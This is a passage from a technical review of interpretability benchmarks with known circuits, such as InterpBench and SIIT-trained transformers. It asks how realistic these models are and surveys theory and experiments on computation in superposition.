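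Tan and colleagues started with 84 InterpBench models and added eight of their own. After they removed duplicates, a defective model and two that were too close to the test set, they had 41 models in 23 groups. One group in the training set contained eight models. A tool's average score over all of InterpBench therefore gives a lot of weight to a few repeated designs.

Evan Anders, who helped revise the training procedure, reviewed the models that were public in 2024. He concluded that some tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. He considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust.

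He did not list the memorised tasks, but cases 33 to 37 might qualify. Each applies an operation to one token at a time, such as checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. The vocabulary is finite, so an MLP can store the answer for every token. These circuits, and those of cases 20, 26 and 29, seem to have only one node, because the median, minimum and maximum of their published effects are always the same. Such a circuit leaves little to discover beyond which MLP stores the answers.

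This makes the ablation results less encouraging than the count of successful tasks suggests. The five tasks that Anders preferred all have an outside node that matters under zero ablation, and they include the two with the lowest accuracy after researchers average every outside node. Cases 33 to 37 have no such node under any single-node test. The clearest evidence for SIIT therefore comes largely from the simplest circuits, although case 13, which judges whether a sequence of numbers is rising or falling, also does well with more than one node in its circuit.

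### Does a network have only one correct circuit?

All of these tests assume that there is a correct circuit to compare with, which may not be true for trained networks in general. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that preserving a behaviour does not uniquely identify a circuit, because other sets of components may preserve it too.

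They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the language Lean. They generated the proofs from fixed rules but varied the names and added irrelevant premises, so differences between circuits were less likely to come from changes in the task. They then extracted circuits from a dense network and from one with 75% of its weights forced to zero.

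Sheng and Fu found low overlap between the two networks, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but high overlap when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. Breaking the ties at random greatly reduced the overlap, so much of the agreement had come from the rule.

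This experiment compares different networks, which could have different circuits even if each had only one. It is therefore better evidence that circuit comparisons are fragile than that a single network has several circuits. Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for the second claim. According to Sheng and Fu's summary, they searched for circuits with little overlap and argue that a language model can have several structurally different circuits for the same task, all of them faithful.

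The choice of ablation adds to the problem. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which changing the ablation could reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. For this reason, the toolkit reports several measures of faithfulness.

Tan and colleagues describe recent work that uses verification software to find circuits in small networks. The software can prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over a whole region of inputs and that the circuit is minimal, but another circuit could still meet the same standard. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, and they consider networks with built-in circuits the clearest source of known answers.

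InterpBench avoids much of the ambiguity by fixing the choices in advance. Its nodes are whole heads and MLPs, its inputs come from the task, and its interventions are swaps. Under these conditions, the labelled nodes are close to the only right answer, because swapping any other node has little or no effect. A different intervention can change the right answer, as it probably does in case 4. If a tool zeroes nodes there and reports extra ones, it has found a real effect, even though the benchmark counts those nodes as errors.

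## How closely do these models resemble naturally trained ones?

Networks trained with SIIT have almost the same weight distribution as naturally trained ones, and pruning them with a circuit-finding tool affects their accuracy in a similar way. But they differ greatly in other ways. Each SIIT network does a single small task, concentrates the work in a few components without backups, and follows an algorithm that a researcher chose. Unconstrained training sometimes arrives at the same algorithm but often doesn't.

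### Weights

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of four models for frac_prevs: the Tracr model, a natural model, and models trained with SIIT and with plain IIT. For each one they made a histogram of the weights in the matrix that writes the first MLP's output to the residual stream. They then measured how far apart the histograms were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of weights that two histograms have in bin $i$, the divergence is

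$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if the histograms are identical, and large if the first has many weights in bins where the second has almost none. Suppose 30% of a natural model's weights are clearly negative, 40% are near zero and 30% are clearly positive. Its divergence is 1.68 from a compiled model with shares of 1%, 98% and 1%, and 0.02 from a trained model with shares of 25%, 50% and 25%.

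The divergence from the natural model was 6.87 for Tracr, 0.16 for SIIT and 0.12 for IIT. The divergence between the SIIT and IIT histograms was 0.04. The exact values depend on bin width and on which histogram comes first (in the made-up example, reversing the order changes 1.68 to 0.81), but these choices are unlikely to explain the more than fortyfold gap between Tracr and the other two.

The comparison covers one matrix in one task, and that matrix is from the MLP that the circuit uses. The spare MLP in the second layer would be a harder test, because the strictness loss may shrink its output in a way that ordinary training wouldn't.

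A histogram also ignores how the weights are arranged. Shuffling all the entries of a matrix would leave its histogram exactly the same but would almost certainly ruin the computation. Even two tiny matrices show the problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both contain two ones and two zeros. The first passes on both inputs, while the second copies the first input twice and discards the other.

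Rotating a compiled model's residual stream would fill the matrix with nonzero weights, so the model could score better on this test without becoming more like a naturally trained one in other ways.

A similar warning applies to language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random noise. In one version, the noise for each weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the original weights, which roughly preserved the histogram of weight values but none of what the model had learned.

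Heap and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained and random models. They had a separate language model describe what seemed to activate each direction the autoencoders found, then scored how well each description identified the tokens that activated that direction. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the random versions scored relatively low. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored close to chance, so high scores were not automatic.

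Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, by checking whether each direction responded to a single token or to many. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, most directions responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A useful measure of realism has to depend on something that training changes, and training changes little more in a weight histogram than the size and spread of the weights.

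### Response to analysis tools

Gupta and colleagues' second test compares how the models respond to ACDC, the tool that removes connections with little effect on the answer. A threshold sets how large a change in the answer is allowed. They ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, replaced the output of every rejected node with its mean, and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then calculated how strongly the models' curves of accuracy against threshold correlated. The table shows averages over five tasks.

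| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Natural and Tracr | 0.57 |
| Natural and SIIT | 0.80 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.86 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.79 |
| SIIT and Tracr | 0.64 |
| IIT and Tracr | 0.56 |

SIIT models therefore respond more like natural models than Tracr models do. The same was true in a larger comparison across 11 randomly chosen tasks.

Plain IIT scored slightly higher than SIIT and had a slightly lower KL divergence. SIIT's strictness may therefore make its models somewhat less realistic, because it restricts which nodes they can use, while natural and IIT models can use any of theirs. The correlations with Tracr also fit this explanation, since SIIT models are slightly closer to the compiled models than IIT models are. But the differences are small, and Gupta and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from them.

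Even a correlation of 0.57 may overstate how much a Tracr model resembles a natural one. Accuracy tends to fall in any model as a tool removes more of it, so two curves can correlate just because both slope downwards. Correlation also ignores the height of the curves, so a model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 80% to 60% correlates perfectly with one that falls from 50% to 40% to 30%. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by comparing average accuracy across thresholds on all 16 main tasks, where the SIIT and natural models were again the most alike.

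It is also unclear how high a correlation a fully realistic model would reach, because the comparison includes no pair of natural models trained from different random seeds. Two such models might not correlate perfectly. If they typically correlated at 0.85, then 0.80 would be about as realistic as a model could get, but if they correlated at 0.99, SIIT models would still be noticeably different from natural ones.

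Gupta and colleagues also ran this test on different models from those in the public benchmark. They trained SIIT and natural models with exactly the architecture of each Tracr model to keep the number of connections equal. The benchmark models have more spare nodes, so their correlations could differ.

ACDC is only one tool, and it works by intervening on the network. SIIT models have very small gradients. They are less natural in this respect, which can cause problems for tools that rely on gradients.

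A test of a language model agent suggests that success on these models may not carry over to natural ones. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain what each component of a given circuit does. The agent inspects a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. They ran it with several language models on 84 InterpBench circuits, and then on a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

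| Language model running the agent | InterpBench: tasks described correctly | Llama-3-8B: components described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 of 10 |

Gemini performed best on InterpBench but was by far the worst on the natural model, Llama. It often treated signals that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it. The Llama circuit included components that looked important but had little effect when changed, which Khan and colleagues deliberately kept in the test. The InterpBench circuits contained only components that the compiled program needs, so this mistake probably lowered Gemini's score less there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the Llama test covered only ten components from a single circuit and the two tests were scored differently.

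### How far the computation is spread out

In a natural language model, many components may contribute a little to an answer, and some can take over when others fail. SIIT models concentrate the computation much more. The clearest comparison is between the node effects that Gupta and colleagues measured on the Mary-and-John task:

| Nodes | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
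| GPT-2 small, in the published circuit | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small, outside it | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| InterpBench model, in the circuit | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| InterpBench model, outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average effect of 0.028 for GPT-2's circuit nodes is higher than their upper quartile, so a few heads must have much larger effects than the others.

The true effects in GPT-2 may be even smaller than these figures. Node effect counts every wrong answer, including any that the model would have given without a swap. The effects of nodes outside the circuit are so close to 0.008 that this value may mostly be GPT-2's ordinary error rate. If so, swapping a typical circuit head adds only about 0.006 to that rate.

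Part of the gap may arise because the GPT-2 circuit lists individual heads while InterpBench labels whole layers, and changing a whole layer would do more damage than changing one head. The GPT-2 figures also depend on a circuit that people reconstructed using particular inputs. Sheng and Fu point out that the heads that appear necessary for this task can depend on whether the replacement sentence swaps the two names or changes the sentence template.

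These qualifications are unlikely to explain a difference between 0.014 and 0.99. The SIIT training objective makes some difference of this kind almost inevitable. If a backup head restored the original answer after a swap, the network's output would differ from the algorithm's and the IIT loss would penalise the mismatch. SIIT therefore trains out the redundancy that makes natural circuits hard to find, unless the researcher writes backup steps into the algorithm.

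Like GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B shows redundancy. The circuit that Khan and colleagues studied in it has alternative routes between its heads, with some acting as backups.

Small natural models may be more concentrated. Huang and colleagues trained two transformers, one with a single layer and one with four, to find the most frequent character in a string. They rewrote each network as an exact program with a separate line for every path through the layers. The program for the single-layer network had 56 lines, and the one for the four-layer network had 16,201,616. Both shrank to three lines after the researchers removed everything not needed to reproduce the networks' answers. The removed lines could still include backups, but the result suggests that most of a natural network can contribute little to a simple task. The concentration of SIIT models may therefore be less unusual for small networks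 than the comparison with GPT-2 implies.

### Choice of algorithm

SIIT trains a network to follow a given program, whether or not unconstrained training would have found it. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks, trained ordinary transformers of the size each program requires, and compared their attention patterns with those of the programs.

The trained network clearly matched the program on only one task, which was counting how often each token occurs when the input has a beginning-of-sequence token. Reversing a sequence produced a partial match. The program first computes the sequence's length by attending evenly to every position, then moves each token to the opposite end. The trained network's second layer moved the tokens exactly as the program does, but its first layer attended mainly to the last position. This is probably a shortcut, since the index of the last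 position already gives the length. The other six tasks showed no match.

Networks trained to sort can learn a different solution from the program's. They apparently sort by counting tokens, so removing one of the program's two layers barely reduced their average accuracy, from 99.8% to 99.0%, and a single layer with two heads reached 99.9%. For reversing, however, removing a layer cut accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.

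Weiss and colleagues also showed that transformers could learn the programs. When they added a loss that rewarded the program's attention patterns, transformers trained on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, reached over 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's. SIIT's success likewise shows that a network can implement the program, but not that it would do so under ordinary training.

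*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six permutation-checking programs. All six could be trained into accurate networks, but a given naturally trained network can implement at most one of them, and may implement none.

Attention patterns are indirect evidence of a model's algorithm, because they show which positions a head attends to but not what it does with the information. Huang and colleagues extracted whole programs from naturally trained models. They trained small transformers on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

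| Type of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Networks that did not | Programs extracted from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the extracted programs are close to what a person might write. One network had to predict which symbols could come next in a string of brackets nested at most four levels deep. It averaged over all the symbols so far, then used the balance of opening and closing brackets to determine which symbols were allowed. InterpBench's case 4, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, works in much the same way. But in networks for two other nesting depths, the head gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, which a standard RASP head can't do.

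Huang and colleagues' network sorts with yet another algorithm. It writes its answer one number at a time. At each step, it selects from the numbers larger than the last one it wrote, favouring the smallest, and it stops when none are left. The `sort_unique` program instead counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and moves them all into place at once. How a model has to give its answer can therefore influence which algorithm it learns.

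For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that coped best with longer inputs, so a typical network might be less orderly. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained one-layer transformers to copy strings made from two letters, swap the letters, or reverse the string. The networks learned all three tasks on strings of 31 to 40 letters, but failed as soon as the strings got longer. When copying or swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too early. When reversing, they got even the beginning wrong, and they also failed on shorter strings.

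A RASP program for any of these tasks works at every length, but the networks that Zavoral and colleagues trained learned something tied to the lengths in their training data, at least for reversing. They also learned to reverse with one layer, whereas Weiss and colleagues' networks needed two. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zavoral and colleagues' networks read the whole input first and then generate the answer letter by letter, which probably gives them extra steps.

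InterpBench's tasks have short inputs, so a natural model could often succeed with this sort of shortcut. Gupta and colleagues' tests of realism do not show which algorithms their natural models learned. One way to find out would be to measure the natural models' IIA, using different ways of matching their nodes to the program's steps. A high score would mean that SIIT had imposed an algorithm close to the natural one.

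Natural models can also differ from one another. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, earlier studies found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for the Mary-and-John task, while the Pythia models consistently use a different one. The paper's own similarity measure supports this, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. InterpBench's model for this task follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit, so even a perfect imitation would represent only one of the ways natural models do the task.

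### Scale

The models differ most obviously in size. InterpBench's model for the Mary-and-John task has about 295,000 weights in its attention and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has about 85 million, nearly 300 times as many, and is itself tiny by current standards.

The circuits are small too. Khan and colleagues counted 163 components in the 84 InterpBench circuits they used, an average of 1.94 per circuit. The circuits range from one to ten components, while the published GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. Circuits for that task tend to need more components in larger models, even when the underlying algorithm stays the same.

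Of the 163 components, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads, so at least 41 of the 84 circuits have no attention head. These circuits cannot move information between positions, so they process each token separately. Khan and colleagues also labelled every component by its role, and the most common label by far was "mapper", with 72 components. A mapper turns one value into another, which for a small vocabulary is a table lookup.

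Natural language models also do this kind of lookup, but much of what makes them hard to interpret is how their components work together, and InterpBench has few examples of that. Khan and colleagues describe its circuits as smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in natural language models. Tan and colleagues, who used the benchmark to train a circuit-finding network, limit their conclusions to models of this kind and recommend further tests on larger, real models.

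Gupta and colleagues call their models realistic for their size, but acknowledge that each has only one algorithmic circuit. A language model uses the same layers for an enormous number of tasks, so its components have to serve many purposes. A model with one small task doesn't need to reuse its components this way, and it has too few features to need superposition.

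## Can known circuits be made to share neurons and compute in superposition?

Researchers have trained several known circuits through the same MLPs, but they have not shown that these circuits share individual neurons. In theory, a large network can compute far more functions than it has neurons, as long as few of its inputs are active at once. Small networks sometimes learn to do this, but whether they do depends on training details such as the choice of loss.

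### Storing and computing

A network can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, which means that its neurons produce more new values than it has neurons. Tracr's compression only stores variables in superposition, because its frozen layers keep their compiled neurons.

The logical operation AND shows how neurons can share work. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes "a and b" exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Four inputs form six pairs, so computing every AND separately takes six neurons. Four neurons are enough if each reads three inputs:

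$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c+d-1), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+c+d-1),$$
$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+d-1), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-1).$$

To read off "a and b", one averages $n_3$ and $n_4$, the two neurons that read both inputs. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Neurons averaged | Reading when a and b are on | Reading when a, b and c are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | $n_3, n_4$ | 1 | 1.5 |
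| a and c | $n_2, n_4$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a and d | $n_2, n_3$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| b and c | $n_1, n_4$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b and d | $n_1, n_3$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| c and d | $n_1, n_2$ | 0 | 1 |

When at most two inputs are on, a threshold of 0.75 gets all six ANDs right. When three are on, all six readings pass the threshold, although only three of the ANDs are true. Raising the threshold above 1 would fix this case but miss the true AND when only two inputs are on. Computing in superposition therefore depends on sparse inputs, just as storing features in superposition does.

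By 2022, Elhage and colleagues believed that networks can compute entirely in superposition. They trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which normally takes two neurons per input because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When inputs were sparse and there were too few neurons for this, the network shared neurons between inputs. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), some neurons cancelled signals that others had sent to the wrong outputs.

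### Several circuits through the same MLPs

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used SIIT to train several circuits into one transformer, because InterpBench's single-task models have too few features. They wanted models with known circuits and polysemantic neurons, partly to test sparse autoencoders.

They wrote high-level models for four tasks:

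- **Balanced parentheses:** decide at each position whether the string so far is balanced.
- **More left than right:** decide whether a string has more opening than closing parentheses.
- **Duplicate remover:** blank out a letter that repeats the one before it, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a".
- **Unique extractor:** blank out every letter that has appeared before, so that the same string becomes "a _ b c _ _".

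The first task needed specially constructed data. Random strings of parentheses are almost never balanced, so a network could score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced". A balanced string passes two tests: it never has more closing than opening parentheses when read from left to right, and the totals are equal at the end. Anders and Garriga-Alonso included many strings that fail only one test, so that swapping the result of either test would often change the answer.

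They first trained each circuit on its own to check that a transformer could learn it. To combine tasks, they merged the datasets and put a token at the start of each sequence to identify its task. They assigned one otherwise unused attention head to read this token. The circuits used separate heads but shared MLPs, so swapping an MLP's output replaced the variables of every task assigned to it.

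Swapping the task ID can create invalid inputs, because token 4 means "c" in the letter tasks but does not exist in the parenthesis tasks. If a swap gives a sequence of letters the ID of a parenthesis task, the high-level model has to compute whether a string containing "c" is balanced. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each invalid token with a random one from the right vocabulary. They could have avoided the problem by swapping only between inputs from the same task, but then training would never have tested the head that reads the ID. The random replacement may make some target answers unpredictable, since the network gets no information about whether the high-level model replaced the "c" with an opening or a closing parenthesis.

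They aimed for 100% on ordinary accuracy, IIA and SIIA, and measured all three on 2,000 validation sequences per circuit. But even perfect scores would not show that the neurons were polysemantic. A swap replaces the output of a whole MLP, so the scores could be perfect whether every neuron served both tasks or half served one task and half the other.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not test which of these had happened, and called their released models "hopefully polysemantic". They could have forced the tasks onto the same few neurons, but they wanted sharing to arise naturally in training. They note that superposition requires more features than the model has room for, so it needs either many tasks or a narrow model. Four tasks with small vocabularies may not have put much pressure on the network to share neurons.

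They also raise a problem with using these models as a benchmark. If a sparse autoencoder trained on one of them doesn't find the features that the high-level model suggests, the autoencoder may have failed, or SIIT may not have produced the intended computation.

An autoencoder could also find features that match none of the program's variables and still describe the network correctly, because SIIT leaves the network free to choose how it represents each variable. Researchers could ablate the MLP's neurons one at a time and record which tasks each one affects. This would show directly whether the circuits share neurons, and it would give researchers a way to judge the autoencoder without relying on its own output.

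### The Universal-AND problem

Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask how many tasks a single MLP can hold. They presume the number of features it can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, but wonder whether each task would correspond to one feature. Theorists have studied a simpler version, in which each task is to compute a single AND.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, introduced the Universal-AND problem. A layer receives $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most $s$ of them equal to 1. It has to compute the AND of every pair, so that a linear readout can recover each one with an error below some limit $\varepsilon$. If $y$ is the vector of the layer's activations, every pair of inputs $b_k$ and $b_l$ needs a readout vector $r_{kl}$ such that

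$$\left| r_{kl} \cdot y - (b_k \wedge b_l) \right| < \varepsilon$$

for every allowed input. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so giving each its own neuron quickly becomes impractical.

Their solution works like the four-neuron example, but with random connections. Each of the layer's $d$ neurons reads any given input with probability

$$p = \frac{\log^2 m}{\sqrt d}$$

and outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if that is negative. To read off "a and b", one averages all the neurons that happen to read both.

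The errors come from neurons that also read other active inputs. In the four-neuron example, half the neurons averaged for "a and b" also read $c$, so turning on $a$ and $c$ gives a false reading of 0.5. With random connections, only a share $p$ of those neurons read $c$, and the false reading is about $p$. Widening the layer shrinks $p$, so the error can be made as small as required.

For a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the required width is

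$$d = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \quad \text{or} \quad d = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The first applies when each input has its own dimension, and the second when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both grow much more slowly than the number of pairs, but the tilde omits powers of $\log m$ that can be enormous. In the first case the width includes a factor of $(\log m)^8$, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million inputs, with base-2 logarithms. A million inputs form 500 billion pairs, and the width still has to be divided by $\varepsilon^2$, so the construction may save little or nothing even at that size.

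Errors can also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correction layers. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a logical circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, if few of the circuit's values are active at any step.

They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. Researchers often train linear probes to test whether a network represents some property, but this result means a probe can find "a and b" in a network that never uses it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the AND for a purpose.

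### Compressing whole networks

A benchmark with many known circuits would need to combine whole computations, not just single ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the theory from logical gates to small neural networks that share one large network. They found that how many of these small networks fit depends on their total parameter count, not their total neuron count.

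The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about a million weights, while a layer with 10 neurons has about 100. The large layer can hold 100 of the small ones side by side if each has its own neurons. If they share neurons and only the number of parameters limits how many fit, the limit is closer to 10,000, before allowing for interference.

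The original calculation underestimated how errors grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it with a slightly different construction, and the main conclusion still holds. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-written weights for many small circuits, each rotating a two-dimensional feature when a condition holds. According to a comment on that post, the construction works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004, where $T$ is the number of small circuits, $d$ is the width of each and $D$ is the width of the large network.

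If the large network is 100 times as wide as each small one, this allows only 40 small circuits, fewer than the 100 that would fit side by side without sharing neurons. Sharing neurons fits more circuits only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide. The comment likewise concludes that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition. That is a problem for benchmarks like InterpBench, whose models are small.

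### How many neurons does computation need?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on how far neurons can be shared. In their version of the problem, the weights determine which list of $m'$ ANDs the network computes, and both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Storing $m'$ sparse features can take as few as $\log m'$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, so computing new features takes exponentially more neurons than storing them.

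The proof for networks that make no errors is a counting argument. If a network can compute many different lists of ANDs just by changing its weights, the weights must contain enough information to identify the list. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the network has to compute any ordered list of 1,000 different ANDs. There are $N = 499{,}500$ pairs to choose from, so almost every list requires at least

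$$\log_2\big[N(N-1)\cdots(N-999)\big] \approx 18{,}929 \text{ bits}.$$

At eight bits per parameter, that is 2,367 parameters. A single layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights and $n$ biases, so it needs at least 49 neurons, compared with 1,000 if each AND had its own neuron.

Forty-nine neurons may not be enough. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any such list exactly, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons when at most two inputs are active. For 1,000 ANDs that formula gives 315, but it leaves out a constant factor that could be large.

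When each input is used in only a few ANDs, Adler and Shavit's network gives every AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. These sets overlap, so the ANDs still share neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set of neurons and read each AND from the neurons that its two inputs share, which works better for inputs used in many ANDs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their own arrangement in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

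The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every possible list, and Shi and colleagues point out that a single specialised function may need far fewer neurons. The Universal-AND construction can also use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow, because it always computes the same set of ANDs and its weights don't have to specify which ones.

### What training finds

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may find a different solution. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a network on the Universal-AND problem with 100 inputs, exactly three of which were on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of 4,950 pairs, followed by a linear readout. Each input and each output had its own dimension, so only the neurons had to be shared.

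The network learned a dense solution in which every neuron contributed to every AND. Each neuron's incoming weights took roughly one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on which of the two inputs has the high weight. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, the groups give these outputs:

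| Inputs on | Both high (A) | Only first high (B) | Only second high (C) | Both low (D) | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

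Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is about $s^2/d$ for the dense solution and $s/(\sqrt d \log^2 m)$ for the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, so the dense solution has the lower variance when the layer is wide and few inputs are active. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network did not give each pair of inputs its own neuron even when it had enough neurons to do so.

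The comparison with the sparse construction is weak evidence about large networks, however, because this network was too small for sparse connections to be a realistic alternative. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for $p$ gives 0.67 using natural logarithms, so the "sparse" construction would connect each neuron to most of the inputs. Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and got a similar pattern in the readout. This suggests that much of the computation depended on the readout, as we would expect from the theorem about random networks.

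The dense solution also depended on sparse inputs. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, training started to produce cruder solutions, such as estimating "a and b" as $0.4(a+b)$. Still, tools that look for a small circuit inside a large network could fail on a dense solution like this one, because if every neuron contributes to every function, there is no small set of neurons to find.

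### The compressed-computation dispute

In another toy model, an unintended detail of the setup produced the apparent superposition. Braun and colleagues introduced a network in 2025 that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Its task was to apply ReLU separately to each of its sparse inputs, which ranged from −1 to 1.

A network that didn't share neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and output zero for the others. The average squared error for each ignored function, when its input is active, is

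$$\frac12 \int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac16 \approx 0.167,$$

so the average over all 100 functions is 0.083. The trained network did better than this, which looked like evidence that it was computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Some of each input therefore leaked into the outputs for the others. Mathematically, this is the same as training the 50 neurons alone to produce

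$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. The network could lower its loss by fitting the second term instead of computing more ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer achieved a loss below 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network trained with leakage returned to that loss when they continued training it without leakage. With a random $M$, the loss improved as the standard deviation of its entries rose to about 0.03, then worsened as it rose further. The neurons worked mostly within the 50 strongest directions of $M$.

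This is strong evidence that the leakage produced the advantage, although it doesn't fully explain how. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from $M$ alone that beat the simple baseline but did not match the trained network's loss or weights. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) showed that a similar network can compute in superposition if it is trained with a different loss. They removed the residual connection and trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, while with squared error it still learned half of them and ignored the rest.

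The exponent in the loss can determine whether a network shares neurons between functions or ignores one of them. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.64 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring a function. The mean fourth-power error is 0.5 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so it favours sharing neurons.

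In the trained network, each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. To test whether these sets of neurons identified the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took every pair of functions with equally large sets and moved the activations produced by one function onto the other's neurons. The network's strongest output always changed to that of the second function. Computing only half of the functions would have given about 28 times the trained network's loss.

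They also replaced the learned sets with sets they designed and set all the weights using just three numbers. The best such network had a loss only about 12% higher than the trained one. This is probably the closest anyone has come to planting a known computation in superposition, but the network has only one hidden layer and the task is very simple. The result also depends on an unusual loss function, so training many circuits through one MLP with the usual squared error may not make them share neurons, even if there are more functions than neurons.

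### Training transformers with few connections

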